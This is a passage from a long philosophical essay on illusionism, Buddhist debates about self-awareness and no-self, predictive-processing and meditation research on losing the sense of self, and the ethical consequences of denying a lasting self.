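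Illusionists have to assume that representing and judging account for everything people mean by "seeming". They must also explain how a brain could represent a feel that nothing has ever had. People can imagine ghosts by combining ideas of things that exist, but it is less clear what ideas they could combine to get the hurtfulness of pain. Frankish suggests that people have a general idea of a simple, directly known inner property and apply it to any state they can recognise in themselves. He compares them to a credulous guest at a séance who talks about "that kind of ectoplasm". This might explain why people think there is a feel, but it does not yet explain why the feel seems so rich and specific. Frankish says the illusion still has to be explained.

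The charge of contradiction therefore fails, because illusionists can define an illusion without mentioning a feeling. But until they can explain the illusion in detail, we can reasonably be more confident that toothaches hurt than that how things seem to us is always just a matter of how we represent them.

### Remembering the sky

Buddhist philosophers in India argued about whether awareness is aware of itself. Dignāga held that it is, based on an argument from memory that Thompson sets out roughly as follows.

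1. When a woman remembers yesterday's blue sky, she remembers seeing it as well as the sky.
2. People can remember only what they have experienced.
3. So she experienced her seeing at the time, as well as the sky.

If this is right, her awareness of seeing was already part of the original experience rather than added later by introspection. Candrakīrti answered, according to Garfield, that a memory needs only the right kind of cause, and Garfield agrees. Yesterday's seeing can cause today's memory of having seen the sky even if the seeing was not aware of itself.

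Śāntideva, a later Mādhyamika, gave the example of a hibernating bear who does not notice when a rat bites him. In spring he wakes with a painful, infected wound and realises that a rat has bitten him. He learns of an event he was unaware of when it happened.

Thompson thinks this is a poor comparison because the bear was unconscious of the bite, while the woman consciously saw the sky. For the cases to match, she would have to have seen the sky unconsciously, and he knows of no evidence that people form this kind of memory from unconscious perceptions. He adds that inferring what must have caused a wound is like inferring from a postmark when someone sent a letter, whereas a memory presents the event as past and as something the person lived through.

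Candrakīrti's side can answer the point about the bear by saying that the bite corresponds to the woman's seeing, which she was supposedly unaware of. She could be fully conscious of the sky without being aware of seeing it. Thompson assumes that conscious seeing always includes some awareness of seeing, but that is what Dignāga's argument was supposed to prove.

Garfield also objects that memory reconstructs the past rather than simply retrieving it. Thompson replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that an accurate reconstruction reuses parts of the original experience, including how it felt to see the sky. Garfield points out that someone who thinks about her own seeing today need not have thought about it yesterday. Thompson accepts this because he claims only that she was aware of her seeing in the background. He also denies that the argument requires a lasting subject.

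They also disagree about whether such background awareness leads to an infinite regress. Garfield thinks each act of awareness would need another to make it aware, and so on. Thompson answers with the example of a melody. A listener hears the last few notes as just past because she retains her hearing of them, without making that hearing a separate object of attention.

This probably answers the charge of regress, but the memory argument has another weakness. A photograph shows where the camera stood, although the camera recorded nothing about itself. A memory could preserve the woman's point of view in the same way. People also sometimes remember a scene from outside, with themselves in it, a view they never had. Reconstruction can evidently add a point of view, so it might also add the sense of having seen the sky. Thompson limits his claim to accurate memories from the original point of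 view, but he still has to show that such a memory brings back how the seeing felt, not just where the woman was and what she saw.

Dignāga's conclusion would threaten illusionism only if the woman's awareness of seeing were itself a feeling, and not just information that a brain state carries about itself. Thompson stresses that this self-awareness is not self-knowledge and can coexist with a deep misunderstanding of one's own mind. The woman could be aware of seeing and still wrongly think that her seeing is non-physical.

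### What each view keeps

Yogācāra philosophers and illusionists both think that people are deeply wrong about experience, but they reject nearly opposite parts of it.

| | Inner owner | Awareness | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogācāra | An error | Real, and aware of itself | Something that appears in awareness |
| Madhyamaka (Candrakīrti) | An error | Real by convention, and not aware of itself | Real by convention |
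| Illusionism | Usually an error | A physical process without phenomenal properties | Real |

Yogācāra holds that the division between subject and object is a mistake, but that the awareness in which it appears is not. Thompson reports that some Tibetan traditions developed this into the view that awareness naturally has no object, and that some meditators say they have experienced such awareness. He and Zahavi disagree with this view because they think that being aware of oneself and being aware of something else always occur together.

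Candrakīrti gives awareness no special status, but that does not make him an illusionist about pain. If a woman says that her tooth hurts, he can accept her statement in the same way as "the chariot is at the gate". Frankish treats everyday talk about how experiences feel more like talk about a play, where someone can sensibly call King Lear's anguish heart-breaking although there was no anguish on the stage. For Frankish, the brain is real in a way that the feel of a toothache is not. Candrakīrti would not rank them like this without ordinary evidence, though a modern follower could accept illusionism as a scientific claim if the evidence supported it.

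A person can also accept emptiness without denying that awareness is aware of itself. Śāntarakṣita, another Mādhyamika, defended Dignāga's argument and held that self-awareness is real only by convention.

### What a mechanism would have to predict

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help, because every main position on consciousness can explain in its own way why people find it puzzling. This is a fair criticism of general explanations, such as the claim that the brain has a simplified model of itself. A mechanism that predicted the details of what people say about consciousness would be more informative.

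A good theory of why consciousness seems puzzling would have to predict, for example, why pains seem more mysterious than beliefs. It should also explain why many people accept that colours are not really in objects but can't accept that their own pains have no feel. Chalmers mentions a study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery in which ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. Graziano's model of attention contributes the same "am aware of" to seeing red and feeling pain, so it does not predict this difference by itself. Chalmers's explanation is that people often use "see" just for picking up information, and use "pain" mainly for a feeling. Some people don't find consciousness puzzling, and a good theory should also predict who they are.

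Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have built a small program that reasons about its own states and produces reports with some of the same structure as human reports about consciousness. They designed it to produce such reports, so it shows that a simple mechanism can do this but not that brains use that mechanism. A better test would start with a system that has to control its attention and has never learned from human talk about consciousness. If it came to describe its attention, but not its beliefs, as something without physical properties, this would be good evidence for Graziano's explanation. Researchers could then use the same model to predict reports that nobody had collected yet, such as how people describe their awareness when something disturbs their control of attention.

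Chalmers considers an argument that if such a mechanism explained everything people say about experience without mentioning experience, they would have no reason to believe in experience. If a draught explains every noise that a man took for a ghost, the noises are no longer evidence of a ghost. But an explanation can involve something without mentioning it. A physicist could explain why people believe there is a table in the room by describing only particles, and the explanation would still involve the table, because the table is made of some of those particles. A realist can likewise say that the explanation involves experience, because experience carries out the mechanism.

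A successful mechanistic explanation of why people report experiences would therefore count most heavily against theories that separate experience from the processes that produce those reports. On those theories, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the reports were true. Realists who think experience carries out these processes would avoid the coincidence, but they would have to say what the feel of a toothache adds to the processes. Illusionists would have to show that their explanation left nothing out, and someone with a toothache would have good reason to doubt that.

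## What happens when the sense of self weakens or stops

Some people report that they have lost the sense of being someone but still think, perceive their surroundings and feel pain. A woman in this state might walk home from a meditation retreat and make tea without feeling that anybody was doing these things. Her report is a problem for self-model theories. If her brain keeps a self-model because the model helps control her body, she should lose control when she loses the model. Either she is describing her experience wrongly, or control does not need a self-model, or the model can keep controlling her body after the feeling of being someone has stopped.

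### Control without a felt controller

Limanowski and Friston (2020), in *Attenuating oneself*, argue that the self-model used in control can operate without a felt self. They start from active inference, a form of predictive processing in which an organism chooses actions by predicting which ones will lead to the states it prefers and leave it least uncertain. To choose, it has to estimate which parts of the world it can influence. They treat this estimate as a kind of self-model that also covers the control of attention, since directing attention is something the organism does. The woman's brain must still be making such estimates when she crosses the road, even if she does not feel like the one crossing it.

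One possible cause is that her brain plans less far ahead, which they call "self-flattening". They doubt that this explains everything, because they connect the depth of planning with consciousness itself. Flattening should therefore dim all of her experience, as some stages of sleep do, and leave her with poor memories of it, but many people describe states without a sense of self as vivid.

Her brain could instead give less weight to evidence about herself. Limanowski and Friston call this "self-attenuation" and think it happens briefly whenever someone moves. Suppose a man is about to raise his hand by 30 centimetres. His brain predicts that his hand is at 30, but signals from his muscles and joints indicate that it is still at 0. If those signals have a weight of 0.8, the combined estimate is 6, and the prediction is mostly corrected away before it can produce a movement. If his brain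 lowers the weight to 0.1, the estimate is 27, and his reflexes move the hand to where the brain predicts it will be. Giving less weight to more complex evidence about oneself could similarly weaken the felt self. But Limanowski and Friston think that an organism that went on ignoring such evidence could not act properly and would probably die, so their proposal fits short episodes better than years of selflessness.

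It is also hard to refute, because a theorist can credit any competent behaviour to a hidden self-model. Researchers need evidence of that model that doesn't depend on what the person feels. One candidate is the force-matching task, in which a device presses on someone's finger and she tries to reproduce the pressure with her other hand. Most people press too hard, apparently because the brain dampens sensations it expects its own actions to cause. People with schizophrenia, who sometimes feel that someone else controls their actions, tend to be more accurate. If a meditator reported no sense of agency and still pressed too hard, her brain would evidently still be distinguishing touches she caused from other touches.

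### Losing control and gaining it

The journalist Gracie Lofthouse was 15 and on a train when she first felt as if she did not exist. Her memories and feelings seemed to belong to someone else. Psychiatrists call this depersonalisation. Many people have it for a few moments, but for some it lasts for years, often alongside depression, anxiety or trauma.

Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, ask why depersonalization is so dreadful when meditators spend years seeking an experience that sounds similar. They think the sense of self comes from the brain's estimate of how well it can get what the organism needs and wants. Moods track this estimate. A violinist who improves faster than she expected feels hopeful, and one who keeps failing at a difficult piece feels frustrated and turns to an easier one.

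Someone in severe, inescapable pain has nothing easier to turn to and cannot stop wanting the pain to end. On this account, her brain first loses confidence that particular actions will work, then that any action will, until it no longer treats itself as a cause of what happens. Her emotions become muted. She also stops seeing opportunities to act, which might be why patients describe the world as two-dimensional.

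A meditator who repeatedly watches an itch without scratching it comes to want relief less urgently. She has learned to change how much a goal matters to her, which the person in pain could not do. She has also seen urges come and go without choosing them, so they seem less like parts of herself. In Metzinger's terms, processes that were transparent become visible to her as processes. Deane and colleagues conclude that depersonalisation comes from an estimated loss of control and meditative selflessness from an estimated gain in control.

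They offer this as an improvement on earlier predictive accounts, which traced depersonalisation to faulty predictions about the inside of the body and so explained numbness but not distress. But their account has trouble with distress too, because if depersonalisation shuts down the feelings that register a loss of control, it is unclear why the state remains so unpleasant.

Deane and colleagues present no data from patients, but psychologists could test their idea with a button that only sometimes controls a light. If they are right, people with depersonalisation should underestimate their influence over the light, and meditators in a selfless state should not. Deane and colleagues expect depression to lower such estimates too, so researchers would have to compare people who were equally depressed.

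### Taking experience apart

Laukkonen and Slagter propose in *From many to (n)one* that meditation gradually reduces thinking about distant and merely possible events, until all conceptual processing stops. On their account, the sense of self stops too, because the self is one of the things a brain predicts.

Prest and Berryman (2026), in *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, describe a more specific mechanism. In their example, a meditator looking at an object notices a slight pressure behind her eyes. When she relaxes it, the object seems less solid. They suggest that each such release lowers her brain's confidence in all its beliefs at one level of its model. Acting on uncertain beliefs is risky, so the brain looks for better information one level down. Normally it would find some and return to the higher level, as when a glance at a wheel confirms that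 the thing in the road is a car. The meditator instead releases the tension again, and the process moves down another level. Her life story disappears first, then the names of things, then whole objects, then shapes and lines. In the deepest states even space disappears, and finally she reaches a "cessation", with no experience at all.

Prest and Berryman draw some of their support from binocular rivalry. If one eye sees a car and the other a house, most people see the two alternate, with short periods of patchy mixture. In one study of Buddhist monks, a single monk had longer mixed periods, which might happen if his brain gave less priority to settling on one object. This is very little evidence for a hierarchy with so many levels. Prest and Berryman acknowledge that they match levels to meditative states only loosely and that nobody has yet simulated the process.

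Prest and Berryman think the higher levels are lost first and that planning then shortens, because lower levels deal with briefer events. Laukkonen and Slagter think meditation shortens planning directly. If a meditator no longer anticipated anything but still recognised a friend's photograph immediately, that would support Laukkonen and Slagter. If a meditator could still anticipate the next beat of a slow rhythm but could not recognise the friend, that would support Prest and Berryman.

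Prest and Berryman also have to explain how someone without working plans continues a long exercise. They answer that the plan returns now and then, and that the person continues by habit in between. This suggests that someone deep in this state could make tea but not follow a new recipe, whereas a weakened sense of self alone need not affect the ability to follow the recipe.

Body-scan meditation seems to work in nearly the opposite way. A meditator moves her attention repeatedly from head to feet, and at first finds places where she feels nothing. Later she can feel her whole body easily, and its edges may then seem to dissolve. In *Learning to attenuate myself*, Becattini, Lifshitz and Miller (2026) propose that the body fades under attention because practice makes the brain's predictions of bodily signals so accurate that hardly any error remains to notice. Similarly, an unchanging patch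 can vanish when someone stares at a fixed point near it.

The body could fade because the brain predicts it too well, or because the brain discounts evidence about it. An unexpected tap on the arm could help distinguish these explanations. If good prediction is the cause, the brain should respond normally to the tap because it didn't predict it. The response should be weaker if the brain is discounting bodily evidence in general. Becattini and colleagues add that meditators may feel their boundaries dissolve partly because their tradition leads them to expect it. Teachers could test this by telling some beginners to expect sharper boundaries.

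### Recordings from meditators

In *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues (2024) asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. In a preregistered analysis, fast beta rhythms weakened in frontal and parietal regions and in the posterior medial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain between the hemispheres. The posterior medial change came from a subgroup who described the most radical experiences, in which they stopped feeling like agents and no longer had a viewpoint located anywhere.

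*Decoding the Self* (Röhr, Atad and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the same project. The meditators had between 115 and 24,837 hours of practice, and all took a three-week course on self-boundaries beforehand. In the scanner, they switched every minute between dissolving their boundaries and deliberately keeping them, with periods of rest in between. They kept their boundaries by attending to particular bodily sensations, and many dissolved them by making a mental gesture of letting go.

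The effect on beta rhythms has some independent support. In *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, Dor-Ziderman, Ataria and colleagues (2016) studied one practitioner who could weaken the boundary by degrees, and partly confirmed the results in a separate group. According to Röhr and colleagues, both projects found a reduction that peaked at 27 cycles a second. But focusing on one's body and letting go differ in effort and attention as well as in selfhood, and any of these differences could affect the rhythm. The three-week course also taught participants what the researchers were interested in.

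Röhr and colleagues used 41 complete recordings to train a program to recognise the dissolved state. The program did best when it used the variety of patterns in brain activity to distinguish dissolution from rest. Its accuracy was about 64% when trained on the same person's recordings and 57% when trained on other people's, compared with 50% for guessing. Because this comparison was with rest, some of the result may reflect meditation in general. Variety is also not specific to selflessness. In *Meditation and complexity*, Atad, Mediano and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of several kinds of meditation and found that brain activity was usually more complex during practice than at rest. They point out that predictive accounts would be compatible with either an increase or a decrease in complexity.

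The participants could start and stop on schedule, so they evidently kept some control. But sitting still in a scanner is easy, and these recordings do not show how well they could have planned or moved.

### Drugs and pure awareness

Psychedelic drugs can produce ego dissolution, in which a person's sense of being separate from the world breaks down. In 2016 Enzo Tagliazucchi and colleagues scanned 15 volunteers who had taken LSD. Volunteers whose frontal and parietal regions became more strongly connected with the rest of the brain reported more ego dissolution. In 2020 Natasha Mason and colleagues gave psilocybin or a placebo to 60 people and measured glutamate, a chemical that excites nerve cells. Higher levels in the medial prefrontal cortex were associated with unpleasant ego dissolution, and lower levels in the hippocampus with pleasant ego dissolution.

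Mason's result suggests that "loss of self" covers at least two states, roughly as Deane and colleagues would expect. But the drugs also alter vision, emotion and thought, so it is hard to link any one brain change to the self. Both studies also relied on questionnaire ratings. Trautwein and colleagues found that changes in their meditators' brains matched what the meditators said in detailed interviews, but not their answers to standard questionnaires.

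Metzinger has studied an even sparser state, pure awareness, in which people say they are awake but have no thoughts, perceptions or sense of being anyone. In 2021 he and Alex Gamma published a 92-question survey of this state, based on answers from 1,403 meditators. The answers fell into twelve groups, including peace and silence, wakefulness, and self-awareness without an ego. The respondents were volunteers who already believed they knew the state, so the survey shows how meditators describe pure awareness, but not how common it is or whether it is really free of content.

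Laboratory studies depend on very few people. *Content-Free Awareness* describes one teacher in a Tibetan tradition who had practiced for more than 50,000 hours. He meditated in a scanner for 30 minutes and rated his thoughts, senses, body, and experience of space and time only after each run. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* describes three men who said they could bring on a long cessation.

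Such reports have to come from memory, which raises a puzzle that Limanowski and Friston also mention. If nobody seemed to be there, how can someone now remember the experience as her own? Candrakīrti's answer to Dignāga helps explain this, because it requires only that a memory have the right kind of cause, not that the earlier state included a sense of "me". But if memory can add a sense of self that was missing from an experience, it can also omit one that was present. A cessation is even harder to confirm, because the meditator can only notice a gap afterwards, as she might after dreamless sleep.

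### When the loss is harmful

About one person in a hundred has depersonalisation that is lasting and serious enough to count as a disorder. They usually know that they exist and that their hands are theirs, but they still feel detached from themselves. Mauricio Sierra and colleagues reported in 2002 that 15 patients had weaker skin responses to unpleasant pictures than healthy people or people with anxiety disorders, so their emotional reactions were weaker as well as seeming weaker. Yet Matthias Michal and colleagues found in 2014 that 24 patients could detect their own heartbeats about as well as 26 healthy people. Such tests are imperfect, partly because people can guess from their usual heart rate, but the result fits the idea that a brain can keep tracking its body while the person feels cut off from it.

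Meditation can have similar effects. In 2017 Jared Lindahl, Willoughby Britton and colleagues published interviews with 60 Western Buddhist meditators who had found some of their experiences difficult. Some no longer felt that their thoughts were theirs or that they started their own actions. Others could not tell where they ended and other people began. The distress ranged from mild and brief to severe and lasting, and some people could not work or needed hospital treatment. Their tradition teaches that there is no self, so knowing the doctrine did not protect them.

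The researchers looked for people who had struggled, so their study can't show how often this happens. Britton and colleagues (2021) got a better estimate for ordinary practice by questioning 96 people who had taken eight-week mindfulness programmes. Meditation had an unpleasant effect on 58% of them and interfered with daily life for 37%. Between 6% and 14% had lasting bad effects, which were associated with signs of dissociation or of being constantly on edge. Only some of these problems involved the self.

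Such cases complicate the contrast that Deane and colleagues draw, because a meditator may practise controlling her attention for years and still enter a state she can't leave. Deane and colleagues could say that the state became distressing when she discovered she couldn't leave it, which would make the ability to return more important than how much of the self disappears. Researchers could test this by interviewing meditators early and following them for several years.

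### Insight, reconstruction or failure

Someone who comes out of a selfless state may be certain she has seen that she has no inner owner. If self-model theorists and Buddhists are right, her conclusion is true. But she could have no experience of an owner without perceiving that there is none. Viewers of Armstrong's stage illusion make the same mistake when they do not see a woman's head and think they see that she has none.

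Metzinger warns that the feeling of knowing something is not knowledge. The brain can produce that feeling even when the belief is false. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave 300 people statements in which one word was an anagram. People who solved the anagram rated the statement as more likely to be true, even when it was false. The effect was stronger when the answer came to them in a flash, although that insight concerned only the anagram and not whether the statement was true.

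The warning also applies to the ordinary conviction that one is a self. Selfless states can still be evidence against the claim that all experience includes a sense of being someone. Zahavi could reply that the meditator's experience was present to her in a way it was not to her neighbour, and that this presence is a minimal self. Reports of losing the sense of agency, boundaries and location do not settle whether that minimal self was missing.

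A Buddhist can answer Metzinger that insight rests on more than a feeling. Vasubandhu argued against the self by analysis, which anyone can check without meditating. Meditation then weakens the habit of believing in a self, which remains even after a person accepts the argument. The resulting insight should also show in conduct, because the person should feel pleasure and pain without grasping at the pleasure or fighting the pain. Studies such as *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, on responses to death, and *Meditation-Induced Self-Boundary Flexibility and Prosociality* have begun to look for such changes.

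This is a good answer to the charge of relying on a feeling. Changed conduct shows that someone's understanding is more than verbal, but not that it is correct, since a false belief can also make people calm and kind. The case for no-self therefore still depends on the analysis.

Some Buddhists do not claim that meditation uncovers reality as it is. The teacher Rob Burbea, whom Prest and Berryman quote, wrote that things do not appear at all without clinging, so letting go of it does not reveal them without the mind's distortions. On his view, a selfless state is a less elaborate construction. This fits both the teaching that emptiness is itself empty and the predictive accounts, in which the brain still has a model but weights or uses it differently.

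The state counts as a failure only if the person does worse at some task. Lofthouse's memories seemed to be someone else's, which was wrong even by Buddhist standards, because conventionally they were hers. A meditator who no longer feels that her experiences have an owner, but still knows which promises she made, has not made this mistake. If she could no longer look after herself, though, her self-model would be failing as a means of control, even if she had stopped believing in an owner that does not exist.

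### Measuring control in a selfless state

A decisive experiment would have to measure what people can do while their sense of self is weakened or absent. Researchers could recruit people with depersonalisation and meditators who can enter such a state at will, and publish their predictions in advance. They would test the meditators once with their sense of boundaries dissolved and once in an equally deep meditation with it intact, so that drowsiness or absorption could not explain any difference. Participants would shift attention on a signal and solve an unfamiliar puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. They could also reach for a target that sometimes jumps, and then do the force-matching task, to test bodily control.

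The researchers would also need to confirm that the sense of self was absent. An interviewer who had not seen the scores could question each participant afterwards. A program with 64% accuracy is too unreliable to confirm the absence in a single short stretch of recording, though it could help if its errors averaged out over many stretches. The tasks themselves could bring the self back, just as opening the refrigerator in Metzinger's example turns on the light. Laukkonen and Slagter call for methods that do not require reports, and measuring how people correct a reach is suitable because they do it without thinking.

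If the meditators did everything as well as before and still pressed too hard in the force-matching task, Limanowski and Friston would have good evidence that a self-model can control a body without anyone feeling like its owner. If only the unfamiliar puzzle became harder, habit would explain much of what people can still do in these states, as Prest and Berryman suggest. Normal performance with accurate force-matching would be the worst result for self-model theorists, because even the hidden self-model they say control needs would then seem to be missing.

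## What follows for suffering and conduct

Buddhists asked whether there is a self because they thought the answer would help people suffer less. In *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015) describe the doctrine of no-self as part of a diagnosis in which suffering comes from craving and aversion, and these come from confusion about how things are. This confusion includes taking oneself to be a self of special importance. The Buddha assumed that suffering is bad, so his advice is of no use to someone who welcomes it.

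Suppose a man learns that a colleague got the promotion he wanted. He is disappointed to miss out on the money, but he also takes the news as an injury to himself and goes over it for weeks. On the Buddhist account, this second kind of suffering depends on his belief in a lasting self whose standing he has to protect.

The Buddhist claim that there is no self is separate from the claim that believing in one causes suffering. There could be no self even if believing in one made people happier. Modelling theories explain why a self-model persists, but they leave open whether it causes suffering, because a model can help an organism survive and still make it miserable. These theories might help predict how much control a person would lose by loosening their self-model, but that person would still have to decide whether peace of mind was worth the loss.

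### Fear of death among Tibetan monastics

If the diagnosis is right, people who stop believing in a lasting self should be less afraid of losing it. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, including Garfield, tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

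In the first part, 520 people rated how connected they were to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years, and how much they agreed that they had a core self that stays the same. A larger group, including 300 monastics, then answered 31 questions about what frightened them in the thought of dying within a year. Four of the questions were about the destruction of the self.

| | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) |
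|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) |
| Scholars' ideal | not asked | 1.53 | 2.23 |

Nearly all the monastics (95%) said the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the prospect of death. Yet they feared self-annihilation far more than any other group did. Their overall fear of death was no higher than that of most groups.

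The researchers also asked 240 monastics, along with Hindus and Americans, to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep the dose or give it to a stranger with the same illness. About 72% of the monastics said they would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years, compared with 34% of Hindus, 31% of nonreligious Americans and 26% of Christians. No lay Buddhists did this task.

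Some of the answers may not mean what they seem to. Two thirds of the Hindus also said they coped with death by thinking that no self stays the same, although most Hindus in the study believed strongly in a core self. The fear questionnaire ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", while the questions about a core self ran in the opposite direction, from disagreement to agreement. If the monastics read the fear scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. Their answers about the medicine and the lay Tibetans' ordinary scores on the same questionnaire make this less likely, but the possibility is worth checking.

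The monastics might also have kept the medicine because they thought a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. Their training might partly explain their fear. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhists, reports that practitioners fear death because they understand it intimately, and use it to combat attachment. But the scholars thought a good Buddhist should have little fear of self-annihilation.

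### Had the doctrine changed how they felt?

Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics had accepted the doctrine of no-self without changing their habitual sense of themselves. Someone who remembers her first kiss feels that it happened to her, whatever she believes about selves. Tsongkhapa likewise held that only long meditation can remove the innate belief in a self, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

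On this explanation, the monastics still feel that they are the same person throughout life but no longer expect that person to survive death, so death would end the only self they really believe in. They were as likely as other religious groups to believe in an afterlife, but they may have expected a stream of events to continue without them.

This is plausible, but it does not explain the answers of the nonreligious Americans. They felt strongly connected to their future selves and believed least in an afterlife, so they should have feared annihilation at least as much as the monastics did, but their average score for that fear was only 3.33. Perhaps monastics think about annihilation more often, or the questions meant something different to them. The researchers also measured what people said about the self, not how they habitually experienced it. A better test would follow novices for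 years and measure both.

No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later work, *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, tested 38 experienced meditators with a task that does not rely on self-report. Participants repeatedly see their own face or a stranger's, under a word that is either about death or merely unpleasant, and then see a blend of the two faces. The brain normally responds to such a change within about a third of a second. In an earlier sample of ordinary people, this response was missing when their own face appeared with a word about death, which the researchers took to mean that the brain was shielding its self-model from the thought of dying. The meditators showed the normal response in the same condition.

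In *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025) gave the same task to 50 people who had often taken ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. They reported less fear of death than either earlier group, but their brains responded like those of ordinary people. So what people say about death can differ from how their brains respond to it. This gives some support to the idea that doctrine may not change habitual reactions.

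The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. People were not assigned to meditate, so the meditators may have differed from the start. Among the ayahuasca users, the supposed sign of denial was unrelated to reported fear. Users who showed more of this sign were more satisfied with their lives (r = 0.36), but this was one of several exploratory comparisons and did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. If the correlation held up, it would suggest that shielding the self-model from death benefits some people.

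### Does belief in a self make people selfish?

Garfield argues in *Losing Ourselves* that believing in a self leads to egoism. He and his colleagues reason that someone who takes herself to be a self divides the world into herself and everyone else, and comes to think that her own interests are especially important. But everyone could reason this way, so no one can be right that they are the centre of the world.

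Thompson, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the inference from belief in a self to egoism a "huge non sequitur". Plato, Augustine, Kant and Simone Weil all believed in the kind of self that Garfield rejects, and all condemned egoism. Some of the strongest arguments against selfishness appeal to the equal dignity of every self.

Thompson is right that egoism does not follow logically from belief in a self. A woman can believe she has a soul and that her neighbour's soul matters just as much. Garfield could still claim that the belief tends to make people selfish. But the medicine task gives little support to this claim, because the monastics denied the self most firmly and gave the most selfish answers. Garfield and colleagues reply that fear of annihilation and selfishness went together, as Buddhist psychology predicts, and conclude that "a little Buddhism may be worse than none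 at all". However, this pattern comes mainly from one group that scored high on both, so it does not show that the more fearful people within each group were also more selfish.

### Suffering without an owner

Even if believing in a self does not make people selfish, the fact that the belief is false might give them a reason to be less selfish. Śāntideva, traditionally described as an eighth-century monk, seems to argue this in a guide for bodhisattvas. *The Śāntideva Passage* (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, 2014) translates the verses, which run roughly as follows.

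1. A woman protects herself from future suffering, although it does not hurt her now.
2. She cannot justify this by saying that the sufferer will be her. A person over time is only a series, and at any moment only a collection, like an army.
3. Suffering therefore has no owner, so there is no difference between her suffering and anyone else's that could justify preventing only hers.
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
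5. She should therefore prevent it wherever it occurs.

Priest and colleagues object that a woman's future is causally connected to her present in a way that her neighbour's future is not. If she drinks too much tonight, she will have the hangover. Siderits replies that this connection puts her in a good position to prevent certain pains of her own, such as those of gum disease, so it is efficient for people to look after their own teeth. But it does not make her toothache worse than her neighbour's, so she should help him when that would prevent more pain.

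Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, raises a harder problem. If the connections that make up a person give her a reason to care about her own future, they also give her a reason to care about it more than about other people's. If they don't, it is unclear why she should care about anyone's future. Śāntideva answers that everyone agrees suffering should be prevented. But people also agree that they may put themselves first to some extent, and both opinions may depend on believing in lasting persons. Harris thinks Śāntideva can't use no-self to reject the second opinion while keeping the first. Harris also imagines a world in which each moment of suffering is unconnected to any other mental event, and he has no intuition about whether to prevent suffering there.

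*Buddhist Error Theory* takes the worry further. Many Buddhists hold that only things with causal powers are real and that wholes are not. If reasons cannot be reduced to anything else, they have no causal powers, and if they consist of desires and beliefs, they are wholes. Either way, nobody ultimately has a reason to do anything, even to relieve pain. The proposed remedy is to treat talk of reasons as a useful fiction.

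Harris himself considers one reply to his argument, that some pain is bad in itself. A marathon runner may welcome exhaustion, but a root canal without anaesthetic seems bad however the patient interprets it. If each isolated flash of pain hurt that much, it is hard to see why its isolation would make it harmless. This gives people a reason to prevent pain that has no owner, but it doesn't show that they must give every pain equal weight.

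Śāntideva faces a further difficulty because, as a Mādhyamika, he cannot say that suffering is more real than persons. Priest and colleagues point out that if he could ignore persons because they exist only conventionally, he could ignore suffering for the same reason. Paul Williams argued that Śāntideva's reasoning works only if it denies even conventional persons, which would leave nobody to become a bodhisattva. Wetlesen (2002) notes in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* that Williams seems to assume conventional persons must be separate individuals.

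A fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator, Gyaltsab, read the verses in a way that avoids this difficulty. On his reading, suffering is bad whoever has it, so anyone who puts herself first has to name a relevant difference between herself and others. This argument is better because it doesn't require denying that persons exist, but it relies much less on no-self. A Christian who believes in souls could accept it. No-self helps only by ruling out one answer, that a lasting self makes a person's own future pain special. She could still answer that she has promised to look after her children.

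Śāntideva may have intended the passage as an exercise for becoming more compassionate rather than as a proof, a reading that Priest and colleagues describe. The verses appear in a chapter on meditation, and those on ownerless suffering are largely missing from the oldest known version, which contains the advice to protect others as a hand protects a foot. Psychologists would need to test whether such an exercise works.

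### Promises, blame and moral standing

A man who borrows £100 from his sister in May and promises to repay it in June cannot escape the debt by saying that no self made the promise, since by the same reasoning no self is entitled to keep the money. Each of the main views can explain why he owes it. For Metzinger, the organism that borrowed the money still exists and remembers doing so. Vasubandhu can say that the events in June belong to the same stream as the promise in May. For a Mādhyamika, the man, the promise and the money all exist conventionally, which is enough for a debt. Thompson can say that the living process that made the promise continues.

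Buddhist philosophers generally did not think emptiness cancelled moral obligations. Tillemans (2011) notes in *Madhyamaka Buddhist ethics* that Nāgārjuna kept the traditional distinctions between virtuous and unvirtuous states and treated them as conventional truths.

The claim that the self is constructed matters more for blame. None of these views includes an uncaused inner decider, so if a thief deserves to suffer only because such a decider chose to steal, he does not deserve to suffer. His victim can still demand the money back, and a court can still try to deter him. Garfield and colleagues describe a Buddhist way of judging actions that does not need such a decider and considers the intention, the act and the result separately. If a man means to steal a patient's medicine but instead takes poison that a nurse has left by the bed, he saves the patient's life. The result is good, but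 his intention is still bad. Similarly, someone who pays for a garden they destroyed helps its owner but does not undo the damage.

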